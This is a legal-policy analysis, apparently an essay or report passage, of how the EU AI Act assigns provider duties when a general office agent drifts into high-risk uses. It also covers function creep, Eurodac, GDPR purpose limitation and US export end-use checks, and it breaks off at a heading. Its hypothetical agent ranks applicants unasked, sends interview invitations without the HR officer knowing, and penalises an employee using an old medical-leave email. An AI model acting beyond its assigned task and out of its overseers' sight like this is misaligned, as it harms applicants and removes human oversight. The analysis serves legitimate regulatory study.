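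## Who is responsible when an agent moves into a high-risk use?

A supplier classifies its office agent before the first sale, but that classification can become wrong later. Under the AI Act, anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A system that is already high-risk may need a new assessment if it changes in a way its provider did not plan. Both rules are based on the assumption that somebody made the change, which is safe for most software but not for an agent that starts ranking applicants by itself.

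### A new purpose

Under Article 25(1)(c), any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a system already on the market if it modifies the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer can therefore become a provider without changing the software. The new provider must meet the high-risk requirements and carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets them. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, expressly includes general-purpose systems that have "not been classified as high-risk".

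The clause is a little odd, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose as what its provider intends, which a customer can't change. Presumably the customer replaces the provider's purpose with its own. But the Act also treats some uses outside the provider's purpose as foreseeable misuse, which does not in itself make anyone a provider. An HR officer who has the agent rank applicants, although its terms exclude hiring, could be misusing it or giving it a new purpose. One could treat a single ranking as misuse and routine ranking as a new purpose. An employer would then not become a provider through a single use, but the applicants ranked on that occasion would lack the protections of the high-risk rules.

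Bisconti and colleagues reach a different result for an employee who uses a general agent to filter job applications. They argue that the agent's provider has the high-risk duties even though the employee started the high-risk use, because human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. But the European Commission makes that point about human reviewers, and it doesn't show that a customer cannot give a system a new purpose, which Article 25(1)(c) assumes is possible. Their conclusion is still right if the provider advertised the agent for any task and never excluded hiring, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat such an agent as high-risk from the day of sale.

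A further difficulty arises when a supplier should have classified its agent as high-risk but did not. On a literal reading, the agent has "not been classified as high-risk", so an employer that uses it for hiring might become the provider and relieve the supplier of the duties it neglected. A court could avoid this result by holding that the agent was high-risk all along, so the employer's use did not make it high-risk.

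### An unplanned change

For systems that are already high-risk, the Act has rules on substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose the provider assessed. Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new assessment. If a third party made the change and the system remains high-risk, Article 25(1)(b) makes that party the provider.

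Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could plan to retrain it every month on new applications and set limits on how far its accuracy may move. Retraining within those limits would need no new assessment.

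Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies these rules to the example of a retailer. The paper is for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. The retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, because the system's purpose and risks have both changed.

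His variants are harder. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Lowering the cut-off is especially awkward because the HR department does it through a settings page the vendor supplied. It changes who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data.

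In most of these variants, the answer depends on what the provider wrote in its first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves fewer changes to reassess, while a narrow one is cheaper but shifts later assessments to customers. The choice becomes extreme with a general agent, because a provider that tried to cover every office task would have to test an enormous number of uses or write very little about any of them.

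The "Blue Guide", the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, allows a company doing a new assessment to keep the tests and documents for anything the change did not affect. National authorities rely heavily on the guide.

### What the first provider must hand over

When a customer becomes the provider, Article 25(2) ends the first provider's role, but only for "that specific AI system". The supplier of the office agent would remain the provider for all its other customers. It would also have to cooperate closely with the new provider. In June, Schnurr complained that nobody knew how far this duty went, and the amendment of July answered part of the complaint by listing three things that the first provider must supply where they are relevant:

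- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The first provider can still protect its trade secrets, so the two companies may argue about how much the documentation has to reveal.

None of this applies if the first provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception is badly drafted. It begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and the paragraph includes the rule that releases the first provider from its role. Read literally, a first provider that forbade high-risk uses would remain a provider alongside the customer that ignored the ban. The rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documents, so legislators probably meant to remove only those duties.

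A supplier now has two reasons to forbid high-risk uses in its terms. A clear and consistent exclusion helps keep the agent out of the high-risk tier, and it frees the supplier from having to help any customer that ignores it. An employer that has made itself the provider of a hiring system must document how the system was built and how accurately it works for different groups of applicants, but the supplier, the only company with this information, does not have to help. Most employers could not produce this documentation, so they would have to stop using the agent for hiring or break the law.

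This is defensible as a matter between the two companies. The employer had a warning, and a supplier that never offered hiring software shouldn't have to open its files to every customer that uses its product for hiring anyway. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr 2026), a companion paper, also raises the concern that stricter duties to share information will lead suppliers to withhold their products from high-risk fields, including medicine, if they regard those duties as uncertain or excessive. But the exception leaves the duties with a company that can't fulfil them, which protects applicants only if someone makes that company stop using the product for hiring.

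The wording required for the exception is also unsettled. Schnurr asks where the restriction should appear and whether a supplier must back it with technical safeguards. If a sentence in the terms is enough, a supplier can obtain the exception with almost no effort.

The original provider may not find out that a customer has become the new provider of its system. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a customer that changes a system to tell the original provider, and a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all do. The new provider must register the system in an EU database, but an employer that doesn't realise it has become a provider won't do so.

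### Suppliers further back

Article 25(4) adds a duty without that exception. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a system, model, tool or service used in it must agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that European Parliament officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers. The amended paragraph now names AI models among the inputs.

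A supplier that forbids high-risk uses could therefore avoid the obligations in Article 25(2) but still owe help under Article 25(4) if a customer builds the supplier's agent into a hiring tool. Schnurr calls the relationship between the two paragraphs unclear. This matters to the customer because Article 25(4) may be its only claim to the documents it needs.

Agents also use services that nobody chose in advance. Suppose the office agent looks up an applicant's last employer with an online search engine. Schnurr notes that an agent may connect to such a service only at runtime, and that the company running the service may not know a high-risk system is using it. A written agreement is hard to imagine here. Yet the exemption for open-source tools would not usually apply, because free-to-use websites are not normally under an open-source licence.

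### Recruiting tools and summaries of CVs

Schnurr also works through several uses of a general-purpose chat system that its provider has not placed on the market as high-risk. In the first, a company builds a recruiting tool on the system. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Article 25(1)(c) fits this case well. The chat system works as before, but the company has deliberately given it a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, and so becomes the provider.

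*Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a more technical version, in which a deployer takes an openly available model, adds software that lets the model act in repeated steps, and connects it to a live database. The paper concludes that the division between provider and deployer "collapses" in such cases. That seems too strong, because a company that assembles an agent from parts and puts it into service under its own name is a provider under the ordinary definition. The division is harder to apply when an administrator has only connected a mailbox to a finished product.

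In the second case, the company licenses the chat system for all its employees. The HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the system to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some have it compare candidates by skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. The Commission's draft guidelines count extracting information from CVs as preparatory, which helps classify the summaries. Comparisons are harder to classify. A table of degrees and dates is probably still extraction, but a column headed "strengths and weaknesses" evaluates the candidates, and an HR officer could quickly rank them from it.

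In the third case, university teachers use the system to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand. The model answers influence the marks, but a textbook would also influence them.

A low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many deployers into providers, which Schnurr thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. But if the threshold is high, an employer could in effect use the system to compare candidates without becoming a provider. The purpose may also change without anyone deciding to change it, as staff gradually come to rely on the system for high-risk work because it is convenient. Schnurr asks the Commission to say when such everyday use amounts to a change of purpose.

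### An agent that acts unprompted

In the last variant, the provider gives the chat system tools and the ability to plan. Once an organisation connects it to its information systems, the chat system may start doing things that contribute to a high-risk purpose, although no one deployed it for that. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because the clause requires a deliberate choice.

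The clause is hard to apply to an agent because it covers parties that "modify the intended purpose", and an agent is not a party and has no legal duties. If an agent drifted into ranking applicants, a regulator would have to find a company whose conduct amounted to modifying the agent's purpose.

The supplier could be responsible, since it built an agent that looks for work to do and could have blocked rankings. If it advertises this initiative, the agent's intended purpose arguably includes whatever useful work it finds. But this argument concerns the agent's original classification, because Article 25(1) covers third parties taking over from the first provider. A supplier that has clearly excluded hiring also has a good answer to it.

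The other party that could be responsible is the employer, which connected the agent to the HR mailbox and benefits from its work. But an employer can give an agent access to letters without intending it to judge the people who wrote them. If access alone made an employer the provider of a hiring system, every employer with a connected HR mailbox would be one, even those whose agents only send acknowledgements.

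Guidance may settle some of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96*, the Commission must issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification. In June the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, was still working on them. The Commission can use the guidelines to explain what counts as modifying a purpose, but not to add a new kind of responsible party to the clause.

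### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues argue that some agents should not be on the market for high-risk uses. They distinguish agents by how the agents change. An agent that chooses among documented tools, learns within a session or looks things up in a set of documents is behaving normally, provided that its provider foresaw and tested this. One that updates its model from what it learns in use may count as substantially modified, unless the first assessment covered the learning. The hardest case is what they call emergent behavioural drift, in which the agent finds ways to use its tools that the provider did not anticipate, accumulates memory that alters how it works, or combines tools to go beyond its documented uses.

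Their argument against such agents has roughly four premises:

1. A provider may sell a high-risk system only if it can show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging.
2. The conformity assessment shows this only for the range of behaviour that it covered.
3. An agent's behaviour can leave that range after release.
4. If the provider cannot trace the drift, it cannot tell whether the agent has left the range or is merely varying within it.

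The April paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. The July amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties, so this conclusion now applies only once those duties take effect.

The first and third premises are hard to dispute. The second needs some care, because the Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release and check that they still comply. This monitoring would have little point if the first assessment had to settle everything. A provider presumably doesn't have to prove beforehand that its agent will never behave unexpectedly, but it does need a reliable way to notice when the agent does.

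The argument then depends mostly on what "untraceable" means. Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and start a reassessment when the difference passes a threshold. An agent with all of this would be traceable. But they also report that researchers have hardly any validated methods for evaluating agents, particularly when several work together. The argument excludes most high-risk agents if traceability requires such methods, but only those from careless providers if good logs are enough. It is sound when a provider has no idea what its agent does, but it does not settle the more usual cases.

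The argument also applies only to systems that are already high-risk. An office agent whose supplier has excluded hiring doesn't have to meet these requirements, even if its behaviour is poorly traced. The argument would therefore keep a poorly monitored hiring agent off the market, but not a poorly monitored office agent that later starts doing hiring work.

### What counts as a change to the system

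Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and it isn't obvious that a difference only in an agent's memory, tools or behaviour counts as one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces much of the uncertainty about who becomes a provider to two open questions: what belongs to a system and how much change is substantial. It offers definitions for the first but leaves the second unresolved.

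New tools are the easiest case because they can give an agent a function it lacked before, such as making payments. Schnurr suggests that guidance should list added tools, new data sources, revised standing instructions and changes to human oversight among the changes that may affect compliance. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, add changes to the instructions for use. On this view, a system can change even when its software does not, so a company that stopped checking a hiring agent's work might have substantially modified it.

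It is less clear whether saving notes to memory changes an agent. The notes could be seen as data the agent works with, like documents in a folder, but Article 43(4) makes an exception for planned learning after release, which would be unnecessary if such learning were not a change. Notes that steadily alter how an agent treats applicants have much the same effect as learning. If the agent remembers that the HR officer rejected three people with career gaps and starts ranking such people lower, it would be strange to call it unchanged because the underlying model is the same.

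The hardest case to fit in is one where only a system's behaviour changes. Schnurr describes a hospital with a chain of AI systems. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. When the first system's provider recalibrates it, the alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Similarly, an office agent can do something new because a different kind of letter arrives in the mailbox, perhaps without any part of the agent having been altered.

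Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats substantial modification as a legal test of whether a system is still the same one. In his philosophical account, a system's identity depends on its function and on the standards for performing that function properly. Function here means what the designers intended the system to do, so it does not change when an agent takes up ranking, whereas the agent would be a new system if function meant whatever it now does. Ferrario adds that equating this function with the Act's intended purpose requires some care for systems built on language models.

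The older product rules help little here. For software, the Blue Guide's test is whether an update changed the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, whether the hazard changed or the risk grew, and whether someone then made the modified product available. Nannini and colleagues observe that this test suits updates released on a particular date. An agent that changes slightly with every task has no such date, and nobody makes it available again after each change. They consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current framework. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, which would help with gradual change but not with sudden change.

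### The office agent under both routes

The route that applies to the office agent depends on how its supplier sold it. The table assumes the high-risk duties are in force. In the middle column, the supplier has properly excluded hiring and the other listed uses. In the last column, it has advertised the agent for any task and excluded nothing.

| Step | Agent not high-risk when sold | Agent high-risk when sold |
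|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff summarise documents | No one has high-risk duties | The supplier is the provider |
| 2. An administrator connects the HR mailbox | Probably no new purpose | No new assessment if the supplier planned for such connections; otherwise possibly a substantial modification by the company |
| 3. An HR officer says "deal with the applications" | The company becomes the provider if she meant a shortlist, but not if she meant replies | No new purpose, because the supplier should have assessed hiring |
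| 4. The agent ranks the candidates unasked | No one is clearly the provider | The supplier is the provider, unless the company took over at step 2 |

The last column is fairly straightforward. The supplier may have assessed the agent badly, and it may be unclear whether an unexpected ranking requires a new assessment, but an authority would at least know where to start. The main doubt is about step 2. If the mailbox was an unplanned data source that affected compliance, the company could have become the provider by connecting it, which few administrators would expect.

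The middle column has two weak points. At step 3, an employer becomes a provider if its HR officer writes "rank these people", but its status is unclear if she writes "deal with the applications". The rule therefore favours employers whose staff give vague instructions, even though those instructions are the most likely to produce an unwanted ranking.

At step 4, the supplier can point to its exclusion and the company can say it never chose the new purpose, and both may be telling the truth. The gap in responsibility is widest when the supplier behaved best, because an agent sold without exclusions would have had a provider throughout.

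Part of the gap closes if the HR officer uses the ranking to invite the top five to interviews, because she has then arguably adopted the new purpose for her employer. The case is strong if she does the same for the next vacancy. This is a reasonable reading of Article 25(1)(c), though the clause doesn't mention adoption or knowledge. Even so, the company takes on the duties late, since it should have completed the conformity assessment before putting a hiring system into service.

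The reading fails if no one sees what the agent is doing. Suppose the agent ranks 42 applicants and sends the interview invitations itself, and the HR officer sees only five new appointments in her calendar. She hasn't adopted a ranking she doesn't know about, yet 37 people have lost their chance of the job. Under data protection law, they could still hold the employer to account and ask what it did with their CVs. Nannini and colleagues cite guidance from February 2026 in which the Spanish data protection authority confirmed that an organisation that deploys an agent and determines why it processes personal data remains responsible despite the agent's autonomy. But under the AI Act, it is unclear whether anyone would have had to test the agent for bias before it chose among the applicants.

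## How does function creep differ from drift, and what limits it?

When the office agent ranks 42 applicants unasked, its use drifts within a minute, without anyone choosing the change. Function creep, the gradual spread of a system to purposes that nobody approved, is slower, and people cause it. The AI Act's rules on a change of purpose depend on identifying the party that made the change, which is hard when dozens of people each made a small part of it. Data protection law sets an older limit by tying personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected them.

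### When a new use counts as creep

Most new uses of old technology are harmless and need no special name, as when a firm buys spreadsheet software for its accounts and later uses it to plan the summer party. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise technology but none had analysed it. He defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute.

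The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. A change transforms that activity if the system ends up doing something different in kind. The change is imperceptible if people take it for a minor extension. According to Koops, function creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change needs discussion. For example, a company innovates if it holds a meeting, decides to use its office agent for hiring and tells its applicants, even if the decision is a bad one. Function creep occurs if its staff arrive at the same practice through a series of small, convenient steps.

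The missing decision matters because an approval covers the risks that somebody considered at the time. The manager who allowed an agent to summarise mail probably thought about confidentiality and wrong summaries, but not about bias against applicants with foreign degrees. A new decision gives managers a chance to consider that risk and the people affected a chance to object. Without one, staff treat the old approval as covering the new use.

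An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects that Koops and others treat creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so we should expect creep. This is convincing for general-purpose agents, whose makers advertise that ability. But Koops's distinction is still useful because, even if every office agent will acquire new uses, companies will differ in whether they stop to consider them.

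### Small steps by many people

Suppose an HR officer has the office agent summarise each job application in a paragraph in March. In April a colleague finds the paragraphs hard to compare and asks for a table of degrees and dates. In June someone adds a column headed "strengths and weaknesses", and in September someone sorts the table by it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the first two steps are probably preparatory, but the sorted table is a ranking. Sorting takes one click and feels no bigger than the earlier steps. Koops likewise writes that creep looks like linear change but is not.

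In function creep, each person who changes the agent can truthfully say that they made a minor improvement, so it may be impossible to name the employee who gave it a new purpose. With drift, no person made the change, but the agent's log may at least show when it happened.

Drift and function creep also need different remedies. A technical block on ranking people would stop an agent from drifting into that use, but it would not stop creep for long if a manager who found the block annoying could have an administrator switch it off. Switching it off would be the next small step in the creep. A committee that had to approve every new purpose would slow creep, but it could not stop an agent from drifting between meetings.

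Drift can also lead to creep through an agent's memory. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes "episodic" memory, in which an agent keeps past sequences of actions as examples of how to do a task. An agent that once ranked job applicants without being asked might therefore do so again for the next vacancy, and by the third vacancy the HR department may rely on the rankings.

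### Eurodac

Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, grew far beyond its first purpose, and this growth is well documented because each expansion required a new law. The EU adopted the first Eurodac regulation in 2000, and the database began operating in 2003. It supported the "Dublin" rules, which make one member state responsible for each asylum application. Officials could compare fingerprints to find out whether an applicant had already applied in another country or had entered the EU through one without permission.

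The idea of letting police search the database came soon afterwards. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), the Commission suggested on 24 November 2005 that security authorities could search Eurodac when they had a substantiated suspicion that a terrorist or other serious criminal had applied for asylum. The Commission acknowledged that the database held data on people "with a clean criminal record", and concluded that the threshold for searching it must always be significantly higher than for criminal databases.

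The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013*, adopted on 26 June 2013, let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, request comparisons with Eurodac data, subject to conditions. It also unblocked the records of recognised refugees, which the earlier rules had blocked once a person received that status. Someone who applied for asylum in 2010 gave fingerprints to a database that the police could not search. Eurodac keeps applicants' data for ten years, so the police could search those same prints once the new rules took effect in 2015.

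By then the next expansion had begun. In May 2015 the Commission proposed exploring the addition of facial images, and in October the Council, which represents the member states' governments, endorsed exploring the use of Eurodac to return people with no right to stay. The Commission published a proposal in 2016 and a revised one in 2020. Parliament and Council adopted the current regulation on 14 May 2024, and the new database began operating on 12 June 2026. The table draws on Peers's comparison of the three regulations in *Resistance is futile* (2024) and on the Council of the EU's *Eurodac* page.

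| | 2000 regulation | 2013 regulation | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Data on irregular border crossers kept for | Two years | 18 months | Five years |
| Police access | None | Under conditions | Simplified |

The 2013 Eurodac regulation shortened one storage period, but the 2024 regulation more than tripled it and added a long list of purposes, including control of irregular migration, child protection, support for the EU's visa database and the production of statistics. Peers notes that even the clause limiting the purposes for which officials may use the data became far broader, though legislators added a general human rights safeguard. According to *New Eurodac enters operation*, a statement by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, Eurodac now connects to a shared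 identity store and a shared biometric matching service, and its design allows for future developments. These changes will make further uses technically easier.

These changes were public. The 2013 regulation mentions police access in its title, and an elected legislature may reasonably decide that catching a terrorist justifies searching asylum seekers' fingerprints. That could be called ordinary revision of a law, but Koops's definition depends on whether people acknowledge how far a system has changed, and there is less evidence of that. Peers points out that the Commission prepared no impact assessment specifically for the latest changes, and calls the explanation for many of them inadequate. For example, one of them extends the database to people under temporary protection, although the EU has so far used that scheme only for people fleeing Ukraine, and the Dublin rules have in effect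 not applied to them.

Legislators voted on every addition to Eurodac, but each vote was about adding to the existing database, so they never had to decide whether to build the present one from scratch. A company that reviews its agent's uses one at a time could make the same mistake by approving each new use without considering whether it would approve all of them together.

### The compatibility test

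The main legal brake on creep in the EU is purpose limitation, a principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not go on to process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose is thus allowed if it is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging this:

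- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, particularly whether they are sensitive, such as health data;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The factors have no fixed weights, and the list isn't exhaustive. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which the GDPR calls the controller, has to weigh them. For the office agent, the controller is the employer.

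The agent's move from summarising mail to ranking applicants may not trigger the compatibility test. The applicants sent their CVs so that the employer could choose among them. The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data and says that using one "is not a purpose in itself". On that view, ranking by software serves the same purpose as ranking by hand.

If the employer had described the purpose more narrowly, as summarising incoming mail, the test would apply, but the ranking might well pass. The two purposes are closely linked, because summaries of applications help someone choose among them. Applicants also expect an employer to compare them, and most of what a CV contains is not sensitive. The consequences count against the employer, since a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. An employer that had set up safeguards, by removing names before the ranking and having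 someone check the result, would still have a reasonable case.

The step that takes the agent into the AI Act's high-risk tier may therefore involve no change of purpose under the GDPR, or a permitted one, because the AI Act attaches purpose to the system whereas the GDPR attaches it to the data. Other parts of the GDPR still protect the applicants. For instance, if the agent sends out the interview invitations by itself, Article 22 generally gives applicants a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made by software alone.

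Purpose limitation is more effective for the rest of the mailbox. Suppose an employee emailed HR in February to arrange time off for medical treatment, and in May she applies for promotion to team leader. The agent finds the old email and ranks her lower because she may be absent again. Arranging leave has little to do with choosing a team leader. She wrote the email because she needed her employer's permission, and it contains health data. She could lose the promotion without ever learning why. There are no safeguards either, so every factor weighs against the new use, and it is incompatible with the original purpose.

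The AEPD points out that a controller must tell people about a new purpose before reusing their data, even if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Having to write the notice forces the controller to make a new decision, which function creep otherwise avoids. But this works only if someone at the company has noticed the new purpose. The AEPD also warns that easy-to-use tools tempt unqualified staff to set up agents outside their organisation's policies. A data protection officer is least likely to hear about the purposes of those agents.

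A company can also build some of the limit into the agent. The AEPD contrasts a single store of memory, from which the agent selects what to use, with memory divided by purpose, case and user. In a divided memory, the February email would be stored with leave requests, and the agent could not reach it when handling promotions. Nannini and colleagues add that memory a company can bound, audit and erase would also help under the AI Act, because accumulated memory can change how an agent behaves. The drawback is that the agent has less information to use. Some of those the UK's data protection regulator consulted argued that access to more context helps agents learn and perform better.

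### What purpose limitation misses

A controller can weaken the principle by choosing a broad purpose at the start. The ICO, the UK regulator, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, that organisations may set purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. The ICO applies the UK's version of the GDPR, but organisations in the EU face the same temptation. If an employer tells staff that it uses their emails for "personnel management", the February message and the promotion both seem to fit. Such a vague purpose is arguably not "specified", so the employer may be in breach from the beginning, but someone would still have to challenge the wording.

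*Mind The Gap* rejects the ICO's framing of the problem. It argues that an agent's purpose cannot be too wide independently of its programming, because the agent's instructions and available tools strictly limit that purpose. On this view, if an agent reads more personal data than it needs, a developer has failed to restrict its access. The paper is right about who is to blame, and the ICO itself says that choices about data and tools "really matter". But access doesn't determine purpose as tightly as the argument requires. An agent with permission to read applications in a mailbox can summarise them or rank them, and no mailbox setting distinguishes between the two.

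*Mind The Gap* also does not account for time. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that agents are useful largely because they remember earlier interactions, and that as those memories build up, the data become less closely tied to the purpose for which they were collected. An agent often asked to read messages aloud could infer that its user has poor eyesight. The user never supplied that information, so it has no original purpose with which to compare a later use.

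Article 6(4) also does not require a compatibility assessment when people have consented to the new purpose. An employer could add a consent box to its application form, but consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and few applicants would dare to leave the box empty. The ICO doubts that explicit consent to the use of sensitive data will often work for agents unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without those data. It adds that the complicated flow of data through an agent makes it harder to remove someone's information after they withdraw consent. The AEPD raises the possibility that an agent might itself give consent on someone's behalf, and says that controllers should not allow this without some kind of control.

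Article 6(4) makes a similar exception for new purposes laid down in EU or national law, if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as security. Legislators can therefore authorize a new purpose by statute, as they did when they expanded Eurodac, while a company would have to justify it factor by factor.

Purpose limitation also applies only to personal data. Suppose a water company uses an agent to summarise maintenance reports, and engineers gradually let it decide when to shut down a pump whose pressure is dangerously high. The AI Act lists safety components in the water supply as high-risk. But if the agent handles only pressure readings and pump numbers, the GDPR does not apply, no matter how far its use has spread or how many homes depend on the pump.

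### Revising the list of high-risk uses

New uses can also fall outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. For example, staff at a letting agency might gradually come to rely on an office agent to rank prospective tenants by the tone of their emails. Annex III covers creditworthiness assessment but not tenant selection as such, so this use is probably outside the high-risk tier, although it can keep someone from getting a home.

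Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the list or modify an existing entry by a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. In judging the risk, the Commission considers factors such as how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts and whether it has already caused harm. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk, if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection.

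Ranking tenants could qualify if housing counts as an essential private service, a category within one of the eight areas. Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list needs amending. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Even a prompt response would therefore take many months, whereas the letting agency's staff could start ranking tenants in an afternoon. The criteria add to the delay because the best evidence of harm appears only after a use has become common.

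Adding a use outside the eight areas takes longer, because only new legislation can add an area. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether a new area is needed. The Act was proposed in April 2021, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. Legislators can move faster when they want to. They passed the July 2026 amendment, which included a new ban on sexual images, within about eight months of the Commission's proposal.

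The slow pace of amendment matters less than these dates suggest, because general agents mostly bring activities that legislators have already listed, such as hiring, lending and marking exams, to people who never bought special software for them. With the office agent, the difficulty is finding out that it has started to rank applicants, and a faster procedure for amending Annex III would not help with that. The letting agency is a less common case, in which a cheap agent makes it practical to judge people in a way that used to take too much time, and the law may have no entry for that use.

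The slow procedure also has an advantage. If the Commission could add whole areas on its own, it could respond to new uses sooner, but it could also extend the AI Act, one entry at a time, to activities that Parliament had never debated.

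## Why is a change of use hard to detect and punish?

A law that regulates AI by its use works only if someone finds out when the use changes. Export authorities have tried to detect changes of use for decades, with inspectors abroad, customs records and the threat of prison, and they still miss a great deal. The AI Act relies mainly on records that companies keep about their own systems. It requires most of these records only for high-risk systems, so if an office agent starts being used for hiring, there may be no record of the change.

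### Diversion and end-use checks

Diversion happens when goods exported to one buyer go to another, or when goods exported for one purpose are used for another. The dairy that sold its pumps to the nerve agent plant diverted them. A middleman may divert goods within days of delivery, and a genuine buyer may do so after several years. In both cases the exporter's paperwork still looks correct.

American officials use end-use checks to look for diversion. Before a shipment, they may check that the buyer is genuine. Afterwards, an export control officer may visit to see whether the buyer has the goods there and is using them as declared. A check is "favorable" if the buyer is complying with the rules and "unfavorable" if there are signs that it isn't. It is "unverified" if the officer could not complete it, for example because the buyer refused access or had no office at the address.

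The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 after shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them. There were only 12 such officers in June of that year, according to Axios (2025). If that number held all year, each officer averaged about 135 checks, or two to three a week.

These checks cover a tiny share of trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that China and Hong Kong received 1,786,369 American exports in fiscal year 2024, and that BIS selected 174 of them, about one in 10,000, for a check after shipment. At that rate, a supplier whose office agent has 10,000 customers could expect an inspector to visit one of them a year.

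The ratio makes the checks look weaker than they are, because most exports are harmless and BIS tries to select the risky ones. But its selection is haphazard. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a companion audit of the controls on Russia and Belarus, found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked for transactions 12 months old and another for transactions up to five years old. None carried out a risk assessment, and most did not know about or use the document that defines a high-risk transaction.

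BIS has also lost track of checks it had already approved, and its managers learned of this from the auditors. Of the 642 checks it selected in China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

### What the results cannot show

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favorable (80%), 38 unfavorable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%).

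The share of goods that buyers diverted could be higher or lower than 6%. Specialists were looking for suspicious shipments, which should raise the figure. But checks can also miss diversion, because BIS usually arranges visits with the company or its government beforehand, and a buyer can sell the goods the day after a successful inspection. The 94 unverified checks could include many diversions or very few. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance.

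The State Department checks arms exports under a separate programme. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Arms buyers may cheat more often, or the State Department may be better at choosing whom to check, but we can't tell which from the two rates alone.

Penalties are no better as a measure of how much diversion BIS finds, because one large settlement can multiply the yearly total. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that the penalties BIS imposed rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The 2025 total included $108 million in administrative penalties, of which $95 million came from a single case against Cadence Design Systems. BIS also counts 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025, but its list includes people convicted over cocaine, stolen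 vehicles and guns bound for Mexico.

### The Cadence case

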